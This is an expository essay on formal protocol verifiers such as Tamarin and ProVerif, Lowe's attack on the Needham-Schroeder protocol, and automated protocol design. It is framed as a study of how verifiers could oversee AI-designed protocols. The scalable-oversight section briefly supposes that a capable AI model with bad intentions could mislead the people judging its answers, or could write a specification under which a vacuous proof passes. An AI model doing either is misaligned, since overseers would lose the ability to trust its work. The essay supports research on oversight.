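# Formal protocol verifiers as overseers of AI-designed security protocols

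## What a protocol verifier checks, and what it could do for oversight

A security protocol is a short, fixed sequence of messages and checks by which two or more parties prove their identity or agree on a secret key. A web browser runs one, called TLS, each time it opens an https page. Phones run another to join a mobile network, and payment cards and messaging apps have their own. Each party plays a role, such as client or server, and a session is one party's run of a role. Protocols build messages from cryptographic building blocks called primitives, such as encryption schemes, hash functions and signature schemes, and often from nonces, which are random values used only once so that an old message cannot pass for a new one. *Introduction to Formal Methods for the Analysis and Design of Cryptographic Protocols* (Bringhenti, Sisto and colleagues, 2023) traces much of the research back to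 1978, when Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published two small authentication protocols that both turned out to be flawed.

A protocol verifier is a program that takes a precise description of a protocol and searches for a proof that it meets a stated goal, or for an attack that defeats it. The two main ones are ProVerif (2001) and Tamarin (2013). Researchers have applied them to TLS, 5G, card payments and the Signal messenger (Delaune 2026, *Formal Verification of Security Protocols*). The result does not depend on who designed the protocol, which makes verifiers interesting for AI safety. If an AI system proposes a protocol that its users cannot judge for themselves, a verifier might be able to check it for them.

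### Why testing misses the flaws

Tamarin's *Initial Example*, a chapter of that tool's manual, uses a protocol of two messages. The client C invents a key k and sends it to the server S, encrypted under the server's public key. The server decrypts it and replies with a hash of k, to confirm receipt:

```
C -> S: aenc(k, pkS)
S -> C: h(k)
```

An ordinary test would run a client and a server and check that both end up with the same key, k. The protocol would pass, but so would a broken version in which the client sent k unencrypted, because the test includes no eavesdropper. *Modeling and Verifying Security Protocols with the Applied Pi Calculus and ProVerif* (Blanchet, 2016) states more generally that functional testing cannot detect security errors, since they appear only when a malicious adversary is present.

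Adding a few hostile test cases is of limited help, because the attacker chooses what to send, when and to whom, and can open several sessions and carry messages between them. An honest party's reply in one session may be what the attacker needs in another. Even in the working version above, the server cannot tell who it is communicating with, since anyone can encrypt a key under a public key. There is no limit to the number of combinations of messages and sessions, and people are bad at searching them by eye. The simplified Needham-Schroeder public-key protocol has only three messages, but Gavin Lowe found an attack on it seventeen years after the protocol was published.

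### The attacker, and two ways of describing messages

Verifiers handle this by using one fixed model of the attacker. The standard choice is the Dolev-Yao attacker, which Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described in the early 1980s. It controls the whole network, so it can read, block, alter, replay and invent messages. It can also take part in the protocol under its own identity, but it cannot break the cryptographic primitives.

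Cortier and Kremer (2017), in *Formal Models and Techniques for Analyzing Security Protocols*, write the attacker's powers as a short list of deduction rules. The attacker can form a pair from two messages and extract either half of a pair. It can encrypt a message with a key and decrypt a ciphertext if it has the right key. No rule lets it decrypt a ciphertext without the key. Suppose the attacker has seen the pair (k1, k2), the pair (k3, a), and a nonce n encrypted under the compound key (k1, k3). It splits the first pair to get k1, splits the second to get k3, joins the two, and decrypts n. Each step is trivial, and a computer can keep trying such steps indefinitely.

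This approach is called symbolic analysis. Messages are algebraic terms, such as `senc(m, k)` for m encrypted under k, and cryptographic primitives are idealized black boxes. Cryptographers more often use computational analysis, in which messages are strings of bits and the attacker is any program with a reasonable running time and access to random numbers. A computational proof bounds the attacker's chance of success. *A Survey of Symbolic Methods in Computational Analysis of Cryptographic Systems* (Cortier, Kremer and Warinschi, 2010) describes computational security as the stronger notion, since it covers every attack by such a program.

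Computational proofs are harder to automate than symbolic ones. An attack in the symbolic model usually gives an attack in the computational model, according to Blanchet, but a protocol with a symbolic proof may still be open to a computational attack. Some theorems show that a symbolic proof implies computational security, but they need strong assumptions, for instance that encryption hides the length of a message and that no key ever encrypts itself. The computational attacker is also idealised, since it cannot measure how long a chip takes to answer or how much power it draws. Neither kind of proof about a design covers mistakes in the code that implements it.

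### Secrecy and authentication

The user has to state a precise property for the verifier to check, because "secure" is too vague. Secrecy usually means that the attacker can never obtain a given value in full. Blanchet contrasts this with strong secrecy, which means that the attacker cannot even detect a change in the value. If the attacker knows half the bits of a key, the key still meets the first definition but not the second. The first definition is useless for a yes-or-no vote because the attacker already knows both words. Privacy properties therefore compare two runs of a protocol. Tamarin's manual gives the example of two elections in which voters A and B have swapped their votes. If no attacker can distinguish the two elections, nobody can learn who voted for whom. Proofs of these properties are harder to automate than proofs about a single run.

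Authentication is agreement between two parties about what has happened between them, and it comes in grades. The *Property Specification* chapter of Tamarin's manual takes four of these grades from Lowe. In each, Alice has finished a protocol run that she believes was with Bob.

- *Aliveness*: Bob has run the protocol at some time, perhaps with somebody else.
- *Weak agreement*: Bob has run it, and believed that he was running it with Alice.
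- *Non-injective agreement*: Bob was also in the role Alice expected, and the two hold the same values for the data that matter.
- *Injective agreement*: in addition, each run that Alice finishes has its own matching run by Bob.

The difference between the last two properties is easy to overlook and can cost money. A bank that carries out the same signed payment order twice still has non-injective agreement with its customer about the amount. Only injective agreement rules out the second payment. Anyone who asks a verifier to prove "authentication" therefore has to know which of the four properties it proved.

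### One rule and one lemma

A verifier thus needs three inputs: a formal model (the description of the protocol that the tool reads), a property, and an attacker. Together they make up the specification. Tamarin has the Dolev-Yao attacker built in, and the user can add to its powers. The manual's chapter on properties has an example in which a party A sends a nonce to B, encrypted under B's public key. Cut down to its essentials, A's step looks like this:

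```
rule A_1_send:
    [ Fr(~na), !Pk($B, pkB) ]
  --[ Secret(~na) ]->
    [ Out(aenc(~na, pkB)) ]
```

The first bracket lists what must be available before the step can happen: a fresh random value `na`, and a directory entry that links some party B to a public key. The last bracket is the result, a message on the network, and so in the attacker's hands. Using a fact normally removes it from the system's state, but the exclamation mark makes the directory entry permanent. The label in the middle has no effect on the protocol. It writes a note in the record of the run, "this value is meant to be secret", for the property to refer to. Tamarin calls a property a lemma, and the one for secrecy is:

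```
lemma secrecy:
  "All x #i.
    Secret(x) @i ==> not (Ex #j. K(x)@j)"
```

If a party marks a value as secret at any moment, the attacker does not know that value at that moment or any other.

Small changes to the specified property or attacker can reverse the result, even when the protocol stays the same. If B also marks the nonce he receives as secret, the lemma fails for him, because the attacker can make up a nonce and encrypt it under B's public key. If the user adds a rule that lets the attacker steal private keys, the lemma fails for A as well. The manual then weakens the lemma to require that either the attacker does not know x or it has stolen the key of a party whom A assumed to be honest. With this change, A's claim holds again. It still fails under forward secrecy, a stricter property that allows the attacker to know x only if the theft happened before the message, because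 the attacker can record the ciphertext and steal B's key later.

### How Tamarin searches, and proofs about nothing

Tamarin proves a lemma by trying to build a counterexample. In the two-message protocol, it starts by assuming that a client has completed a run with server S and key k, that the attacker knows k, and that nobody has stolen S's private key. It then works backwards. Only one rule lets a client finish, and that rule requires the client to have sent k encrypted under S's public key. The attacker could only have got k by decrypting that message, which takes S's private key, and the only way to get that key is to steal it. This contradicts the starting assumption. Every branch ends in a contradiction, so Tamarin proves the lemma, in five steps. If Tamarin had explained every step in a branch without reaching a contradiction, that branch would have been an attack trace, which is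 a complete sequence of steps that breaks the property.

According to Tamarin's *Introduction*, if the automatic search ends, it returns either a proof that covers any number of sessions or a counterexample. The search may never end, in which case the user can guide the proof by hand.

A proof can also be vacuous, meaning that it succeeds only because the situation the lemma covers never arises. Suppose the example above lacked the rule that enters public keys in the directory. A's step could then never happen, so no party would ever mark anything as secret, and the lemma would be trivially true. *MASTA* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system in which language models write input for Tamarin, notes that a formal model whose protocol never runs still gets the verdict "proved". Its scoring of the system's output therefore marks down proofs that take fewer steps than an expert's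 version.

The usual precaution is to add a second kind of lemma, marked with the keyword `exists-trace`, which requires only that one successful run exists instead of guaranteeing something about all runs. Leonard (2025), in a worked example on a blog, uses one to check that Bob can receive a message Alice sent him. The check takes little effort, and it catches the missing directory rule. But if a protocol runs correctly and its author has left out the label `Secret`, both lemmas hold even if the attacker knows every value in the protocol.

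### ProVerif and its false alarms

ProVerif takes a different route to an unlimited number of sessions. It translates the protocol and the attacker into Horn clauses, which are if-then statements with a single conclusion. Write `att(m)` for "the attacker can obtain m". The power to encrypt becomes

```
att(x) ∧ att(y) → att(senc(x, y))
```

and a step of the protocol becomes a clause of the same shape: if the attacker can obtain a message that the server accepts, then it can obtain the server's reply. To test whether s is secret, ProVerif asks whether `att(s)` follows from the clauses.

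The translation discards some information. Clauses don't record how often or in what order they have been used, so a finite list of them can represent endless sessions. Nonces also become less fresh, because a clause treats a nonce as a function of the messages its maker has received. Two sessions with identical inputs therefore share one nonce, where a real protocol would have two. Despite both simplifications, the clauses yield everything a real attacker could learn, and perhaps more. ProVerif's proofs are therefore sound, because if `att(s)` does not follow from the clauses, no real attacker can learn s.

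The attacks ProVerif derives are less certain, because its Horn clauses let the attacker repeat a step that the protocol allows only once. Cortier and Kremer construct a small example. A party publishes two nonces, each encrypted under a key that only it holds. It offers to decrypt one ciphertext, once, and then to reveal a secret to anyone who can show it both nonces. The secret is safe because the attacker can get only one of the ciphertexts decrypted. In the Horn clauses, though, the offer to decrypt becomes an if-then statement that the attacker can apply twice, collecting both nonces and deriving the secret. ProVerif tries to rebuild a real run of the protocol from any such derivation. If it succeeds, the user gets an attack trace. Otherwise, ProVerif reports that the property "cannot be proved", and the user has to work out whether the protocol or the translation is to blame. Delaune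 credits a 2022 extension, which lets users supply lemmas and axioms, with reducing both false attacks and inconclusive runs.

ProVerif may also run forever. It works by resolution, which merges two clauses into a new one when the conclusion of one matches a condition of the other. The decryption clause matches itself, so merging can produce a clause about doubly encrypted messages, then one about triply encrypted messages, and so on without end. ProVerif avoids this particular loop by not merging on conditions as general as "the attacker has some x", which match everything. This works well in practice but doesn't guarantee that ProVerif will stop.

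Tamarin does not make these simplifications. Once a step consumes a fact, that fact is gone, so a single offer to decrypt can be used only once, and every attack trace is a real run of the formal model. Tamarin's rules are also well suited to protocols with counters or other stored state, which have traditionally been difficult to analyze in ProVerif. However, the user often has to supply intermediate lemmas before Tamarin's search will finish. ProVerif generally requires less work from the user, but more of its results need interpretation.

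### What no tool can do

Better engineering could not remove either tool's failure to stop, because checking secrecy is undecidable when the number of sessions is unbounded. No program can always return the right answer for every protocol and every secrecy property. The proof encodes the Post correspondence problem, an undecidable puzzle about lining up strings, as a protocol that leaks its secret exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Cortier and Kremer note that the construction needs no nonces. Delaune adds that if a protocol can create unlimited nonces, secrecy remains undecidable even when message length is capped.

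With a fixed number of sessions, the problem becomes decidable, and determining whether an attack exists is NP-complete. Blanchet sketches an argument that it is in NP, in which one guesses an attack and then checks in polynomial time that it works. The result dates from 2001 and was not easy to prove, because the attacker can still choose among infinitely many messages at each step.

These results involve three kinds of tool. A finite-state model checker, such as FDR, limits the number of sessions and the size of messages, then explores every remaining state. It always finishes, but if it finds no attack, it has ruled out attacks only within those limits. Protocol verifiers such as ProVerif and Tamarin remove the limits and have a built-in model of the attacker, but they may not give an answer. Scyther, an older tool, always gives an answer, but sometimes only for a bounded number of sessions.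 Proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle are more general and can express anything the other tools can. A person or an AI system writes a proof, and a program called the kernel checks each step. Lawrence Paulson used Isabelle to analyze protocols in the 1990s. But the user of a proof assistant must define the attacker, and a failed proof attempt produces no attack trace and may mean either that the protocol is broken or that nobody has found the proof yet.

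### The hope for oversight

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can check AI work that they could not produce or fully judge unaided. The standard definition, from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), is supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Many proposals rely on a human judge with AI help. In debate, an AI system argues both sides of a question and a person picks the winner. In the 2022 paper's experiment, people answered hard multiple-choice questions with help from an unreliable chat assistant. They beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. These results are encouraging, but the participants had no easy way to be certain of any single answer, and a more capable assistant with bad intentions could have misled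 them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight techniques in production.

Persuasive writing cannot help a bad proof pass a mechanical checker. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, uses the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a short statement but a proof far too long for most people to audit. If both are written in Lean, the kernel checks the proof, and a person only has to check that the formal statement means the same as the theorem. That means reading a few lines instead of hundreds of pages. *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* extends the idea to auditing code from untrusted AI systems. Such audits are needed. Ammann (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, writes that AI agents can produce more software in an hour than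 human teams used to produce in months, and that the ability to verify it has not kept pace.

A mechanical verifier with no insight of its own might be able to check the work of a much more capable AI system. Security protocols look like a good place to test this because the designs are short, standard definitions of the attacker and the main security properties already exist, and the verifier's results can be compared with decades of published flaws. The AI system would propose a protocol, the verifier would return a proof or an attack trace, and a person would read the specification.

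This case is less simple than Miranda's for two reasons. First, ProVerif and Tamarin are large search programs, whereas Lean's kernel only checks steps that somebody else has found. An engineer can replay an attack trace by hand to confirm that it works, but a verdict of "proved" from ProVerif depends on its translation and search being correct, so both belong to the trusted base, the set of things one must believe without proof. Second, the specification is longer than a theorem statement because it includes the whole formal model, with every rule and label that could make a proof vacuous. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes verification, which is checking whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which is checking whether the specification was the right one. The machine does the verification, but if an AI system writes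 the specification as well as the protocol, a person who can read Tamarin's language still has to do the validation.

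## The Needham-Schroeder protocol: a flaw found after seventeen years

Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder wanted two computers on a large network to be able to confirm each other's identity. The public-key protocol that Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, proposed for this has seven messages. Four of them fetch public keys from a trusted server. The other three do the authenticating, and most later work assumes that the parties already have each other's public keys and looks at those three alone. Alice (A) starts the protocol, Bob (B) responds, and Na and Nb are their nonces:

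```
1.  A -> B:  aenc((Na, A), pkB)
2.  B -> A:  aenc((Na, Nb), pkA)
3.  A -> B:  aenc(Nb, pkB)
```

In message 1, somebody calling herself Alice asks to talk to Bob and sends him Na in secret. As in Tamarin's two-message example, this proves nothing about the sender. Message 2 is meant to prove Bob's identity to Alice. Only Bob can open message 1, so a reply that contains Na should come from him. Message 2 also contains Bob's challenge, Nb. Only Alice can open message 2, so message 3 is meant to prove her identity in the same way.

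Needham and Schroeder end their paper by warning that protocols of this kind can easily contain "extremely subtle errors" that everyday use would probably never reveal, and they ask for techniques to verify them. In 1981, Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Sacco found that nothing in the key-fetching messages shows that a public key is current, so an attacker can replay an old one whose private key has leaked. Timestamps fix this problem. The flaw in the three core messages went unnoticed until 1995.

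### Two interleaved sessions

*An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (Lowe, 1995) describes an attack involving a third party, here called Charlie (C). He is an ordinary network user with his own key pair, and Alice has some reason to contact him. In the trace below, lines marked `a` belong to Alice's session and lines marked `b` to Bob's. `C(A)` stands for Charlie posing as Alice or intercepting a message meant for her.

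```
a1.  A -> C:     aenc((Na, A), pkC)
b1.  C(A) -> B:  aenc((Na, A), pkB)
b2.  B -> C(A):  aenc((Na, Nb), pkA)
a2.  C -> A:     aenc((Na, Nb), pkA)
a3.  A -> C:     aenc(Nb, pkC)
b3.  C(A) -> B:  aenc(Nb, pkB)
```

Charlie decrypts Alice's first message, which he is entitled to do, and re-encrypts its contents for Bob. Bob's reply is encrypted under Alice's key, so Charlie can't read it and forwards it to Alice unchanged. It looks exactly like the reply she expects from him. She decrypts it, assumes Nb is Charlie's nonce, and sends it back to him encrypted under his key. Charlie now has the Nb he needs to complete the protocol with Bob.

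Alice and Bob have both followed the protocol correctly. Bob reasoned that only Alice could decrypt message 2, so whoever sent back Nb must be Alice. He was right that only Alice could decrypt it, but she then gave Nb to Charlie, who sent it to Bob. Bob now believes that Alice has been running the protocol with him, when her only session was with Charlie. Of the four grades of authentication in Tamarin's manual, Bob gets aliveness, since Alice has run the protocol, but not weak agreement. He also wrongly believes that only he and Alice know the two nonces.

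How much this matters depends on how the parties use the nonces afterwards. Needham and Schroeder had suggested that the parties might number their later messages starting from one of the nonces, so that nobody else could insert a message. If Bob treats the nonces as proof of origin in this way, Charlie can keep posing as Alice for the rest of the session. In Lowe's example, Bob is a bank, and Charlie sends it both nonces and an order to transfer £1000 from "my account" to Charlie's. Charlie can steal the money this way even though he still can't read anything that Bob encrypts for Alice.

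### One added name

Lowe's repair is to put Bob's name in the second message:

```
2'.  B -> A:  aenc((Na, Nb, B), pkA)
```

The trace now stops at line a2. Charlie can still forward Bob's reply to Alice, but she is running the protocol with Charlie and expects to find his name inside. She finds Bob's name instead and stops. Charlie can't change the name because he can't open the message. He also can't write a new message with the right contents because he doesn't know Nb.

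Lowe presents the change as an instance of a design principle that Needham had co-written a year earlier: if a message's meaning depends on who somebody is, the message should name them. Needham and Schroeder had already applied this reasoning to a different protocol in their 1978 paper. They explained that the server's reply to Alice must contain Bob's name, or an intruder could alter her request and leave her talking to the wrong party. They missed the same danger in the flawed protocol, which appears a page later.

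### Finding the attack by machine

A year after the first paper, Lowe's *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* showed that a general-purpose tool could find the attack. The tool, FDR, is a model checker for CSP, a notation for describing processes that run in parallel and exchange messages. Given a description of a system and a description of permitted behavior, FDR checks whether every sequence of events the system can produce is permitted.

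Lowe described Alice, Bob and the intruder as three processes. The intruder's process keeps track of the nonces it has learned and the encrypted messages it can't open. At any point it may intercept a message, replay one, or build a new one from nonces it knows. It also has its own name and public key, and Alice may contact it. To state the property, Lowe added marker events, like the labels in a Tamarin rule. One records that Alice has started a session with Bob, and another that Bob has accepted a session with Alice. The property holds if the second event occurs only after the first.

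FDR confirmed the corresponding property for Alice, so she is never wrong about having reached Bob. For Bob, it returned the attack above, a sequence of eight events after which he accepts a session that Alice never tried to start.

The system was about as small as possible, with one initiator, one responder and one intruder. Each had a single nonce, so Alice and Bob could each run the protocol only once. When Lowe put in the repaired message, FDR found no attack. Meadows reports in *Analyzing the Needham-Schroeder Public Key Protocol* that each of the two checks on the repaired version generated 251 states and took about thirty seconds, most of it spent compiling the input. The flaw that human readers had missed for seventeen years shows up even in a system this small, and the hard part of finding it had been writing down the right intruder and the right property.

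### From one session each to any number

A search of 251 states does not directly rule out attacks on a network where thousands of users run the protocol at once, because Charlie might learn something useful from a third or fourth session. To extend the result to larger systems, Lowe proved by hand that any attack on the repaired protocol, in a system of any size, would also appear in the small system that was searched.

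Lowe's proof for the repaired protocol examines how an intruder could answer a nonce challenge. Suppose Bob sends Nb to Alice in message 2 and Charlie manages to return it. Charlie can't decrypt the message, so somebody must have decrypted it for him. Lowe proves that Charlie can arrange this only by replaying the encrypted part as message 2 of another session and learning Nb from what follows. That session must be Alice's, because nobody else can decrypt the message. The repaired message contains Bob's name, so Alice accepts it only if she believes she is talking to Bob. In that case Bob's belief about her is true, and there has been no attack. The argument fails for the original protocol because message 2 doesn't contain Bob's name, so Alice may accept it while believing she is talking to Charlie.

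Deceiving Alice would likewise require only one extra session, run by Bob, and FDR had already checked that combination. Lowe also shows that several intruders with many names, keys and nonces are no stronger than one, because every step of their attack still works if one renames them all to a single identity.

The proof assumes that honest parties choose fresh nonces, that a ciphertext from one message never passes for a different message of the protocol, and that nobody alters a ciphertext without the key. Lowe points out that the last condition can fail in practice. Under cipher block chaining, a common way of encrypting long messages, an attacker can sometimes cut a ciphertext into pieces that are themselves valid ciphertexts, and then the proof does not apply. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) later removed much of this worry with a computational proof that the repaired protocol withstands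 active attacks if implemented with standard, provably secure primitives.

Hand proofs about protocols had a poor record by 1996, so it helped that Meadows checked the repair with the NRL Protocol Analyzer, a special-purpose tool from the US Naval Research Laboratory. The tool starts from an insecure state and searches backwards, with no limit on the number of sessions. It reproduced Lowe's attack on the original protocol and proved that the repaired one had both authentication properties. Proof assistants can also handle unlimited sessions. In *The Inductive Approach to Verifying Cryptographic Protocols*, Paulson (2001) used Isabelle to analyze Needham-Schroeder and two other protocols against a spy who holds some users' private keys. He estimated that analyzing a protocol could take as little as a week or two of human effort.

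### Why BAN logic had accepted the protocol

Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1989) had formally analyzed the protocol before Lowe, in *A Logic of Authentication*. They used a logic introduced in that paper, which became known from their initials as BAN logic. It tracks what each party is entitled to believe. An analyst rewrites each message as a statement, lists what the parties believe at the start, and applies a few rules to work out what they believe at the end. One rule, put informally, is that if you believe only you and Joe know a secret, then an encrypted message containing that secret comes from Joe.

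The analysis did find a weakness. Burrows and colleagues had to assume that the public keys from the server were fresh, which is the problem Denning and Sacco had raised. For the three core messages, the logic derived the result a designer would hope for, that Bob ends up believing that Alice believes Na is a secret between them. In Lowe's trace this is false, because Alice believes that she shares Na with Charlie.

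Much of the failure stems from the starting beliefs, which include Bob's belief that Nb is a secret between him and Alice. The analysis therefore assumed secrecy and used the rule about shared secrets to reach its conclusion. In the attack, Charlie knows Nb before Bob receives message 3, so the assumption is false by the time Bob relies on it. Burrows and colleagues acknowledged this limit in their first section, which allows for hostile intruders but sets aside untrustworthy participants and the unauthorized release of secrets, citing Dolev and Yao for work on such questions. Meadows also attributes the failure to the logic's assumption that participants do not divulge secrets, since the attack requires a participant who does.

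Rewriting the messages also hid the flaw. In the logic, message 2 becomes the statement that Nb is a secret shared by Alice and Bob, while the real message contains two random numbers and no names. Burrows and colleagues justified the additions by arguing that Bob would not send the message unless he believed the statement. That is true of Bob, but Alice cannot tell that the message came from him. The rewritten message included Bob's name, which Lowe would add to the real message six years later, so Burrows and colleagues had in effect verified something closer to the repaired protocol.

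This was a known hazard of the method. Boyd and Mao argued that BAN logic made it easy to approve unsound protocols. In response, van Oorschot's *An Alternate Explanation of two BAN-logic "failures"* traced one of their two examples to misplaced trust in a server and the other to a message rewritten incorrectly. Machine-checked proofs carry the same risk. In *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, Paulson (2022) recalls proving a protocol correct in Isabelle after replacing its odd use of exclusive-or, a bitwise operation, with ordinary encryption. The version with exclusive-or turned out to be completely broken.

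### Was it a flaw at all?

Needham did not think Lowe had broken the protocol, and Paulson, who knew him, remembers that he was "jolly annoyed". The 1978 paper assumes an intruder who can alter, copy, replay and forge messages anywhere on the network, but it offers its service to "principals that choose to communicate securely". *Keynote Address* (Needham, 2000) states more bluntly that the people were honest, the programs were correct, and only the environment was "thoroughly wicked". Those assumptions exclude Charlie, a participant who cheats. Paulson concludes that the protocol is correct by its own criteria but fails under the Dolev-Yao attacker model, which became standard only later.

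In Lowe's formal model, FDR can find this attack only if the attacker may also be a user. The first event in FDR's trace is a request for Alice to connect to the intruder, so the trace cannot begin if the intruder has no identity that Alice could contact. The messages and the tool are the same in both cases.

This is a fair defense of the 1978 paper but a weak reason to use the protocol, because the victim is Bob, who has not dealt with anyone dishonest. His safety depends on whom Alice talks to, which he can neither see nor control. That might be acceptable among the staff of one laboratory, but a bank cannot assume that its customers never contact someone dishonest.

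An analysis can also assume too much about what can go wrong. Besides Lowe's attack, Meadows's tool found several on the original protocol in which a party confuses names with nonces. In one, Alice is fooled while trying to authenticate herself to herself. Meadows grants that proper message formatting usually prevents such confusions, but values the results for showing where the formatting matters. Paulson is critical of such attacks in general because many published examples require two nonces to fit in a space meant for one, and he blames a research community that rewards new attacks. Neither FDR nor the NRL Protocol Analyzer could have settled that dispute, because each searches only the behavior that its user has allowed.

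## Protocols proposed by search programs and screened by verifiers

Lowe repaired the Needham-Schroeder protocol himself and then used FDR to check the repair. *A First Step Towards the Automatic Generation of Security Protocols* (Perrig and Song, 2000) describes a system, automatic protocol generation (APG), that also automates the design. Its generator writes candidate protocols and its screener analyzes them. APG is the closest precedent for an AI system that designs protocols and a verifier that checks them, although its generator only lists possibilities and has no understanding of security.

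### Listing protocols from the cheapest up

The user gives APG the property to achieve, the primitives and keys that each party starts with, and a cost function. The cost function assigns a number to each operation, such as sending a nonce or encrypting a message. For a smart card with a fast encryption chip and a slow link to its reader, the number would be low for encryption and high for each transmitted item.

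The generator sets a cost limit, lists every protocol below it, and sorts them from lowest cost to highest. The screener tests them in that order, so the first one it proves correct also has the lowest cost. If none passes, the generator raises the limit and starts again. This method works only if adding to a protocol never lowers its cost, which Perrig and Song require of every cost function.

The difficulty is the number of candidates. Perrig and Song represent each message as a tree, with names, nonces and keys as the leaves and operations such as encryption above them. Alice has about a thousand possible first messages with trees of depth 4, and about eight million with trees of depth 6. A thousand choices for each of three messages make a billion protocols, which would take more than a year to screen at 20 a second.

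To shrink the search, the generator never repeats an item within a message, never sends a long-term key, and always puts Alice's name in the first message where Bob can read it. It also ignores the order of items inside a message, which Perrig and Song admit may make it miss a correct protocol. They call these restrictions intuitively reasonable but do not try to prove that the best protocol satisfies them, so the search finds the best protocol only among those the generator can write.

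Most of the remaining protocols are badly broken, and two quick tests remove nearly all of them. In the impersonation test, one intruder poses as Alice and another as Bob, each knowing only public keys. A protocol that lacks a necessary encryption fails this test. In the replay test, an intruder records one honest session and resends its messages without altering or decrypting them, which catches protocols that misuse nonces. Neither test interleaves sessions as Lowe's attack does.

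### What the verifier let through

The candidates that pass both tests go to Athena, a protocol verifier Song introduced in 1999. Like Tamarin, Athena searches backwards over any number of sessions and may never finish, but it finished for every candidate in this study.

Perrig and Song tried APG on mutual authentication, in which Alice and Bob each prove their identity to the other. They required injective agreement, the strictest of Lowe's grades. They ran one search for protocols that use a key Alice and Bob already share and another for protocols that use public keys.

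| | Shared key | Public key |
|---|---|---|
| Cost limit | 10 | 14 |
| Protocols generated | 19,856 | 46,518 |
| Broken by impersonation | 12,098 | 46,378 |
| Broken by replay | 18,770 | 40,687 |
| Broken by at least one of the two | 19,449 | 46,408 |
| Passed to Athena | 407 | 110 |
| Proved correct | 2 | 1 |

On a 400 MHz Pentium II, generating and pruning 2,000 protocols took about a second. Athena checked about five protocols a second, so it needed about 80 seconds for the 407 shared-key candidates. Without the pruning, checking would have taken more than an hour.

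The one public-key protocol that passed is familiar:

```
1.  A -> B:  aenc((Na, A), pkB)
2.  B -> A:  aenc((Na, Nb, B), pkA)
3.  A -> B:  Nb
```

This is Lowe's repaired version of Needham-Schroeder, with the last message unencrypted. The same protocol without Bob's name in message 2 is one item shorter, so the search would have reached it earlier. The two quick tests would not have caught its flaw, which takes an interleaved session to exploit, so Athena had to reject the protocol.

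One of the shared-key results is also a simplified version of a published protocol. The international standard ISO/IEC 9798 has a three-message protocol in which Alice's last message encrypts both nonces under the shared key. APG generated a version in which she sends Bob's nonce back unencrypted, and Athena proved that both parties still get agreement. When Perrig and Song changed the weights used to rank protocols to match the smart card, the top-ranked protocol had one more encryption and a shorter second message.

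Later in 2000, Perrig and Song's *Looking for Diamonds in the Desert* extended APG to three-party authentication and key agreement. But the number of candidate protocols grows exponentially with the number of parties and messages, and *A Search-based Approach to the Automated Design of Security Protocols* (Hao, Clark and Jacob, 2004) describes both versions of APG as limited to about three or four messages. *AGVI*, by Song, Perrig and Phan, combined the generator and verifier with a tool that automatically implements the finished protocol.

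### Evolving protocols against BAN logic

In work beginning with *Searching for a Solution* (2000), John Clark and Jeremy Jacob used a program that starts with a random protocol and improves it by small changes, instead of listing every protocol. This search needs a measure of how close a bad protocol is to a good one, which a verifier such as Athena does not provide because it returns only a proof or a counterexample. Clark and Jacob took their measure from BAN logic, the logic of beliefs in which the flawed Needham-Schroeder protocol had passed analysis. Their program scores each protocol by how many of the desired beliefs the parties reach.

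Hao joined them to extend the method from shared keys to public keys. Their program stores each message as a row of whole numbers and decodes each number by taking a remainder. Suppose there are three parties, nine possible keys, and a sender who currently holds five beliefs:

```
21   8   20    7    5    34   13
A    S   kAS   b2   b0   b4   b3
```

Dividing 21 by 3 leaves a remainder of 0, which stands for Alice, and dividing 8 by 3 leaves 2, which stands for the server S. The third number selects a key. The other four select beliefs for Alice to send, where `b0` is a blank. Any row of numbers therefore decodes to a message in which the sender states only things it believes, so the program can change any number at random and still get a meaningful message.

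To score a protocol, the program goes through it message by message, applies the rules of BAN logic to update the receiver's beliefs, and counts how many of the user's goals hold after each message. The fitness is a weighted sum,

```
fitness = w1·g1 + w2·g2 + ... + wM·gM
```

where `gi` is the number of goals reached after message i and `wi` is a weight. The program then uses simulated annealing, a standard search method that accepts some changes for the worse early on so as not to get stuck, and fewer of them as it proceeds.

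The search needed partial credit to succeed reliably. In one experiment, Alice and Bob had to learn each other's public keys from a server and confirm them to each other in seven messages. When the weights rewarded progress along the way, between 70% and 90% of runs found a protocol that met every goal. When only the goals reached at the end counted, Hao and colleagues had one success in twenty runs. Seven messages is well beyond APG's range, and Clark and Jacob had already evolved some protocols with nine messages.

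Hao and colleagues also tested the program on an online library of 45 published protocols. They worked out each protocol's assumptions and goals in BAN logic and had the program generate a matching protocol. It succeeded for 38, and the other seven needed features that the logic lacks. Zhou and Foley later built a generator that searches in the opposite direction, from the goals towards the assumptions, also using rules drawn from a logic.

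### What "provably secure" meant

The full title of Clark and Jacob's first paper includes the phrase "provably secure protocols", and the claim is true in a narrow sense. A run of the scoring program derives the goals from the assumptions through valid steps in BAN logic. Clark and Jacob (2002) write in *The Heuristic Evolution of Security and Insecurity* that the protocols' "abstract executions are in fact proofs of their own correctness". But the calculation includes no attacker. The proof concerns what honest parties may conclude if the assumptions are true, and its messages are statements of belief that somebody still has to turn into real messages.

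In the library experiment, Hao and colleagues wrote the same assumptions and goals for the original Needham-Schroeder public-key protocol and for Lowe's repaired version, and the program returned the same protocol for both. That protocol signs its messages and differs from both versions, so it does not necessarily have the original's flaw. But a specification that fits the broken and repaired versions equally well does not steer the search away from the flaw.

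Needham and Schroeder's 1978 paper also contains a shared-key protocol, in which a server gives Alice and Bob a new key for their conversation. Denning and Sacco pointed out that Bob cannot tell a new key from an old one that has leaked. To fit this protocol into BAN logic, Hao and colleagues had to assume that Bob believes the key is fresh. The program's five-message solution relies on this assumption, and the server sends Bob the key with nothing to show when it was made. For the corrected version, Hao and colleagues dropped the assumption and kept the goals. The program then found a seven-message solution in which Bob first sends the server a nonce and gets it back with the key. Both solutions are correct according to the logic, so a person has to read the assumptions to see that the first is unsafe.

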